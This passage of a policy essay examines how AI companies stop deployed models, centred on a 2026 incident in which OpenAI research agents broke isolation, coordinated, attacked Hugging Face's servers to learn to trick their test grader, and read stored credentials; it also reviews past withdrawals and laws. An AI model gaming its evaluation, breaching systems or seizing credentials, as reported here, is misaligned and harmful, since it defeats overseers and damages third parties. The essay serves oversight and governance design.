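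By 8 July the agents were communicating again. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what the agents did next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face to try to learn how to trick the program they believed was scoring their test.

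The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. On the first day, the agents went from reading Hugging Face's confidential data to running commands on its servers in about eleven and a half hours. A company that needed a day to escalate a warning would have been too late to prevent this, even if it had detected the first intrusion immediately.

OpenAI is not known to have done anything to end the attack. Around 1:30 on the morning of 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but nobody has shown that a person intended this. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later, it still did not know which model was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the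 break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

The alarm that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July and concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of OpenAI's security tools. On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence, and OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

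Removing the research model from internal use took longer than stopping the test. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the responders had stopped the first run, it shut down one more little-used version from the same family.

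OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Not For Private Gain points out that no such monitor was running on these tests. OpenAI's claim is plausible, but it has since improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so we should expect the new system to recognise the incident. An alert also needs someone to act on it, and when one arrived on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI let the test continue.

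OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", a passage Axios also highlighted in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart when models misbehave, which suggests that this was unclear before. Nobody outside the company has published a check of its response. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's investigation and remedies.

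### Other withdrawals and rollbacks

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter, on 23 March 2016. Users taught it to produce racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch. A week later the company accidentally switched it back on during testing and had to remove it again, which shows that withdrawing a model also involves keeping it offline.

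Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, on 15 November 2022. Scientists quickly showed that it produced convincing nonsense with invented references, and Meta removed the demo two days after releasing it.

Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people on 22 February 2024, three weeks after launching the image generator. It had produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google had acknowledged the problem the day before, after complaints spread online. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he hoped to restore the feature within a few weeks, but it began to return only at the end of August.

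OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best documented of the shorter cases. On 25 April the company finished releasing an update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's review of 2 May, some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its standard tests and a trial with users looked good. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

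OpenAI removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It withdrew GPT-4o for commercial reasons, not because of a dangerous fault. Many users protested, including some who had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner. On 8 August Sam Altman promised that paying subscribers could keep the model, and it was back within days. The case shows how quickly customers can make a company reverse a withdrawal.

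xAI has restricted its Grok chatbot at least twice. In July 2025, an update led Grok to post antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI noticed the posts the next morning and suspended Grok's written replies that afternoon, after the update had been active for 16 hours. The company acted more slowly when users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, a practice that spread in late December 2025. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and five days later it announced a block on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia had meanwhile blocked Grok altogether.

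A blank in the table means the figure is unknown or does not apply. The last column gives the time from a model's launch, or from the start of the problem if that came later, until the company had finished stopping the model or putting the first restriction in place.

| Case | Detection | Escalation | Decision | Execution | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tay, 2016 (history) | | | | | 16 hours |
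| Galactica demonstration, 2022 (history) | | | | | 2 days |
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 (history) | Up to 20 days | | | | 21 days |
| GPT-4o rollback, April 2025 | 2 days | | Up to 1 day | 1 day | 4 days |
| Grok's replies on X, July 2025 | Up to 13 hours | | | | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o removal, August 2025 | | | | | |
| Grok's image editing, January 2026 | | | | | About 2 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Up to 3 days | | | Under 5 hours | 3 days |
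| OpenAI's research agents, May to July 2026 | 14 days | 32 days | 22 days | 10 days | 78 days |

In the last row, the split between escalation and decision is a matter of judgement. Escalation ends on 27 June, when responders who could have stopped the test learned of the message board, and the 22 days until they stopped it count as the decision. If only the incident's leaders could have decided, most of those days belong under escalation.

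The escalation column is otherwise empty. Companies describe what went wrong with a model more readily than who told whom about it or who decided what to do. The Commerce Department ordered the Fable 5 suspension, and incident responders stopped OpenAI's tests. In the other cases, executives such as Altman explained or announced the decision, but the companies do not appear to have published who gave the order. We therefore can't tell whether any board, safety committee or safety officer has ever caused a company to withdraw a deployed model.

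The quickest voluntary stops followed public embarrassment. Tay and Grok posted publicly on X, so the companies could easily notice the problem. But a model gives advice on culturing a pathogen in private conversations, and the users who wanted it have no reason to complain. A company that can react to a scandal in 16 hours may still take weeks to find that kind of fault.

### What slows a stop

Ambiguous evidence delays the decision even after the right people have seen it. The responders on 27 June knew the agents were communicating, and OpenAI's testers had sensed something was wrong with GPT-4o, but in both cases the company had an argument for continuing that seemed reasonable. The government and Anthropic disagreed about Fable 5 partly because the industry has no common scale for rating how serious it is when someone bypasses a model's safeguards.

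Anthropic is drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a technique on four points: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must add, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same. For the most serious cases, Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures immediately "upon confirmation of severity". It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for reports around the clock, which should speed up escalation. But the promise applies only after confirmation, the step that would take time in the Saturday case.

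Executives have a reason to wait for better evidence before withdrawing a model that customers depend on. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that some business software automatically adopts a developer's latest model. A company could therefore have relied on Fable 5 without choosing it, and discovered this only when its own product failed. Access was suspended three days after launch, when relatively few customers can have rebuilt their work around the model. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be much harder, and executives would probably face more pressure to delay than in the Fable 5 case.

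Withdrawing a model is more complicated when cloud partners also offer it. According to the newsletter, Fable 5 disappeared from Amazon's cloud on the same evening as everywhere else, but Anthropic hasn't explained whether its own engineers could remove it or had to ask Amazon. When access returned, Anthropic restored its own services first, on 1 July, and promised to re-enable access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible". If the model had been removed in the same order, some business customers would have kept access to a dangerous model after the public had lost it.

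A partner can also act before the developer does. By 10 June, Microsoft had removed Fable 5 from a tool its own staff used, because Anthropic's requirement to keep data for 30 days conflicted with Microsoft's rules, but it kept selling the model to customers. The episode shows that a company may apply different standards to its employees and its customers, though Microsoft's reason had nothing to do with danger.

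Internal use makes it hard to know when a withdrawal is complete. A product has a known list of places where customers can reach it, but researchers save many versions of a model as they train it and build further models from them. OpenAI's staff were searching for one family of models and didn't find the last running version until 29 July. The Fable 5 order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as to customers, but the company hasn't described how it cut off its own staff or how long that took.

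### An older model to fall back on

A company can withdraw a model more easily if an older one can replace it. When OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it could restore the previous version. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout the Fable 5 suspension, including Claude Opus 4.8, which had been its most capable generally available model before Fable 5. Tay and Galactica had no predecessors to replace them, but probably few people depended on either.

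Keeping the older model running also lets a company reverse a withdrawal quickly. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o to ChatGPT within days in August 2025 because it had never stopped offering the model to software developers.

However, a rollback isn't always the fastest way to stop a model. OpenAI needed about a day to replace GPT-4o, whereas Anthropic apparently disabled Fable 5 in an evening. Engineers have to replace a model while keeping the service running for everyone. OpenAI dealt with this by first changing the model's instructions, which reduced the harm a day or more before the rollback was complete. That works for flattery, but it would be risky for a model that helps people make biological weapons, because users who had got past one set of instructions might get past the next.

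The older model may also share the fault. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was among the models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and reproduce the exploit. Customers who moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 therefore still had access to that ability, so moving them prevented little harm whether or not it was dangerous. Before relying on a rollback, a company has to run the test that revealed the new model's fault on the old model too, which adds time to the decision.

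### Published weights

None of these measures works on a model whose weights the developer has published. Meta removed the Galactica demonstration in 2022, but researchers could keep running their copies of the model because Meta had also released the weights to them. OpenAI could restrict access to its research model in July 2026 only because the weights had never left its control.

Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack shows why some people value this permanence. Its staff first tried to analyse the attackers' commands with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they looked like attacks. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on their own computers, where no company could cut off their access partway through. They finished in hours what would normally have taken days.

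At that point Hugging Face also thought the attackers might be running a model with published weights. If so, no developer could have withdrawn the model, and Hugging Face could only have defended its own systems.

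## Rules and designs that would strengthen the power to stop

The companies wrote most of the rules described so far and can usually change them. Laws and outside agreements can make an internal role harder to ignore or abolish. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general do this for its Safety and Security Committee, but they bind only OpenAI. California, Illinois, the EU and the White House have each produced rules that cover several developers, but none of these rules clearly requires a company to name a person who can withdraw a deployed model.

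### California's SB 53

SB 53 places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the text of the law in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the rules. The company must comply with its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

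California's SB 53 makes a company keep the promises in its safety framework but lets the company choose what to promise. If a framework authorised a safety officer to withdraw a deployed model and the chief executive stopped her, the state could take the company to court. If the framework mentioned only "escalation procedures", the state would have little to enforce. Microsoft's promise that it "will pause" deployment when it can't mitigate a risk could become enforceable, provided Microsoft relies on the document containing it to comply with SB 53. xAI says only that it "may" shut a system down, so leaving the system on would break no promise. Companies' lawyers therefore have a reason to avoid the precise wording that would help an engineer in an out-of-hours emergency.

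The maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million. Anthropic took in that much roughly every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The Saturday case would probably not count as a critical safety incident at first. Advice on culturing a pathogen becomes one under SB 53 only when it results in harm, so the company would have no duty to report the conversations while it could still prevent an attack. (A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count before anyone is hurt.)

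SB 53 helps directors find out about problems. Companies must give employees who work on safety risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers internally. They must share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but need not share a report with anyone it accuses of wrongdoing. This gives the board information that a chief executive can't legally filter, though a report could take up to three months to reach it.

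Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) judged the law against ten principles and called it "foundational but limited". The analysis also asks whether disclosure rules can deal with catastrophic risk. Disclosure helps with the power to withdraw a model mainly if the company has given someone that power.

### The EU Code of Practice

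The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a rule on withdrawal. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute) commits signatories to continue developing, offering or using a model only if its severe risks are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, or soon won't be, the company must restrict, "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary". The commitment covers models that customers already have, and the word "use" seems to extend it to models that only staff use.

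The code is voluntary, and Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign. Companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the law behind the code. But since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on these models, including by recalling a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Signatories must also assign responsibility for severe risks at every level of the company. The code describes one arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient. A board committee oversees the company's risk management. The executives who run research or products manage the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and must not also run research or products. A head of audit, or someone in a similar role,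 tells the board whether the company's risk management is adequate.

Under this arrangement, the executive in charge of an emergency may also run the product that would go offline. This has a practical advantage, because she commands the engineers who can switch it off. The chief risk officer has less reason to keep the product running, but the code doesn't require the company to let him stop it. A signatory could follow the arrangement in full and still have nobody outside the product side who can order a withdrawal.

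### Illinois and the White House accord

A new Illinois law will require outside auditors to check whether senior staff at large AI developers have real authority. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, large developers must publish a framework much like California's and hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the rules.

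An auditor could use that clause to ask whether the safety officer can take a model offline without permission, and the company would have to publish the answer, with redactions allowed for trade secrets and security. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the law doesn't require any officer to have that power, so a company whose safety officer could only give advice might receive an embarrassing audit and still comply.

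The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. No reported term gives the committee authority to withdraw a model. A signatory could make its committee's powers enforceable by writing them into its California framework.

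| Rule | Deadline for reporting an incident | Enforcement | Must the company name someone who can withdraw a model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | No |
| EU code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European Commission, through the AI Act | No, though it must assign incident response |
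| Illinois law | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No, though auditors assess senior staff's authority |
| White House accord | None reported | None | Not as far as is known |

The Illinois penalties come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Deciding before the emergency

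To withdraw a model dependably, a company would have to do more than these rules require. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a dedicated team keep a range of restrictions ready, including a full shutdown, and that customers agree in advance that developers may impose them. A hospital whose contract says the model may be unavailable for a day has a reason to keep a fallback, and the executive who orders the stop can worry less about the hospital suing.

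The company can also set triggers in advance. In the Saturday case, a rule could require the engineer on duty to turn off all answers about culturing pathogens if the monitor flags 20 conversations on the subject in one day (the numbers here are invented). If no senior person reviewed the evidence within two hours, the model would go offline automatically, so an executive's absence would no longer keep it online.

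However, a trigger catches only what its designers expected, and the advice in the Saturday case took a roundabout form that nobody had tested for. Pranksters could also set off the trigger by holding 20 suspicious conversations. And staff may be reluctant to admit that the evidence meets the threshold, which was Holden Karnofsky's objection to Anthropic's old policy. That objection is much weaker when the trigger only blocks answers about pathogens for a few hours. Companies would probably do better with several triggers for small restrictions than with one that shuts down everything.

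Drills would show whether the plan works outside office hours. A company could hold one at three in the morning, forbid staff from calling the chief executive, and time each step from the alarm until the last user loses access. Engineers could practise the shutdown itself on a model that is about to be retired, or on a small share of traffic.

A useful drill would have staff decide what to do based on evidence as unclear as what OpenAI's responders saw before the Hugging Face attack. Judging the evidence is the hardest step, and a drill that starts by telling everyone the model is dangerous would leave it out. No developer appears to have published results from a drill that includes this step.

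### Independent checks on management

Jonas Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense against Risks from AI* (2023) applies a model from corporate risk management to AI developers. Research and product teams form the first line and manage the risks of their own work. Risk and compliance specialists form the second line, and they advise and challenge those teams. Internal auditors, who are independent of management, form the third line and report to the board on whether the other two are doing their jobs. The EU code recommends a very similar arrangement.

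In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett argues that internal auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers. OpenAI's former directors could have benefited from such a source of information in 2023. Schuett also accepts that internal audit slows a company down, that management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who are able to recognise bad practices.

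Before an emergency, auditors could check whether the engineer on duty has working credentials to switch off a model, whether she believes she is allowed to use them, and whether the telephone numbers in the emergency plan are current. If she doesn't believe she is allowed, the company can fix that before she has to act. Auditors work over weeks or months, so they wouldn't switch off the model themselves.

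Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, could learn of a problem much sooner than an annual auditor. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). METR's review of Anthropic's August Risk Report appeared months after the models it covered. An embedded evaluator could have raised concerns while those models were new.

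Such an evaluator can only advise unless the company grants more authority. It would help if evaluators could report directly to the board and demand a short pause while directors read the evidence. Evaluators who depend on the company for access and become friendly with its staff may grow reluctant to raise problems. Rotating them would reduce this risk, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company's systems work.

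### Five officers who can stop a model

If a company gives several people the power to withdraw a model, it has to decide how many must agree. Suppose there are five officers who judge independently. Each has a 0.6 probability of recognising a real emergency and a 0.02 probability of wrongly calling for a stop in a harmless scare. These numbers are invented.

If any one of them may stop the model, and each calls for a stop with probability p, the chance of a stop is

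1 − (1 − p)^5

because the model stays online only if all five decline to act. If at least three must agree, the chance is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

where the terms cover exactly three, exactly four and all five officers. Putting in 0.6 and then 0.02 gives these results, with a two-officer rule added for comparison:

| Officers needed | Real emergency caught | Harmless scare causes a stop |
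| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 68% | Under 0.01% |

Requiring three officers to agree nearly eliminates false stops but misses almost a third of emergencies. Requiring two looks like a good compromise, though requiring only one could be better, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Moving from two officers to one catches another 7.7 per cent of emergencies and adds false stops in 9.2 per cent of scares. If there are N harmless scares for every real emergency, the one-officer rule is better when missing an emergency does more than about 1.2 × N times as much harm as a false stop. With 100 scares per emergency, the threshold is 120 times as much harm. A missed biological attack could easily exceed that if a false stop lasted an hour, but the threshold would be harder to reach for a modest fraud problem and a stop that lasted a week.

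The 99 per cent figure depends heavily on the officers being independent of each other, and real officers wouldn't be. They would probably read the same logs and hear from the same monitoring team. Suppose the team detects 75 per cent of emergencies, each officer recognises 80 per cent of those, and nobody notices the ones the team misses. Each officer still catches 60 per cent overall, but the chance that at least one of them acts falls from 99 to 75 per cent. The three-officer rule does slightly better than before, at 71 per cent. Adding officers would then barely help, but a second source of evidence might help a great deal.

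Officers who rely on the same information can also make the same mistake. If a faulty dashboard led all five to back a stop in 2 per cent of harmless scares, the three-officer rule would produce false stops at that rate, more than 250 times the rate in the table.

Pressure from above does the most damage when several officers must agree. Suppose all five officers fear for their jobs, and each would act in only 20 per cent of emergencies. The chance that at least one acts is still 67 per cent, but the chance that at least three do is only 6 per cent. The 67 per cent may be too high, because each officer may wait for one of the other four to act.

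### One person to stop, several to restart

These figures support letting a single officer stop a model, provided the company can quickly correct a false stop. The company could require several people to approve the restart, so that an impatient executive can't turn the model back on alone.

Hazardous industries already separate the decision to stop work from the decision to resume it. US federal rules for offshore oil and gas (30 CFR 250.1930) require operators to let anyone on a rig stop work that creates an imminent danger. Whoever receives the order must obey at once, and work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the rig decides that the danger has passed. An AI developer would have reason to involve more people in the decision to resume, because the executive with ultimate authority is also losing revenue during the pause. At least one should be someone the chief executive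 can't dismiss, such as a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

If the officer stops a model by mistake on Saturday night and the people who approve a restart can't meet until Monday, users lose the model for the rest of the weekend. It seems better for the company to keep enough people on call to review a stop within hours, and for the stop to last until they approve a restart. If it instead expired automatically after, say, four hours unless a second officer extended it, a dangerous model would return whenever no second officer could be reached. The officer should also be able to choose a smaller step, such as turning off answers about pathogens, so that a hospital could keep using the model for other work.

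Someone could misuse the power to stop a model. An angry employee might take the model offline, or an intruder might do it with stolen credentials. At a listed company such as Anthropic, an officer could bet against the shares before giving the order. A company can reduce these risks by recording every stop and by issuing credentials that can stop a model but can't change or copy it.

The EU code's definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as people. This is a realistic concern, since OpenAI's agents read credentials for one of the company's security tools in July 2026. A misaligned model that obtained an officer's credentials could withdraw the model monitoring it. A company should therefore require a second person to approve stopping a monitoring system, even if one person can stop everything else.

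Reluctance to use the power may be the hardest problem to solve. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the authority to stop work before the rig exploded in April 2010 and killed 11 people. The crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them, and the work continued. The authority couldn't help people who didn't recognise the danger, and insisting on a delay took some courage because the rig was behind schedule. An engineer who withdraws a popular AI model on thin evidence may cost her employer tens of millions of dollars and then have to justify her decision.

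The offshore rule forbids reprisals against workers who stop a job. SB 53 protects employees who disclose certain dangers to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, but it doesn't clearly protect an engineer who switches off a model. Her employer could protect her by promising in its framework not to punish anyone for ordering a stop in good faith. SB 53 requires a company to comply with its framework, so California could then penalise the company for breaking that promise.
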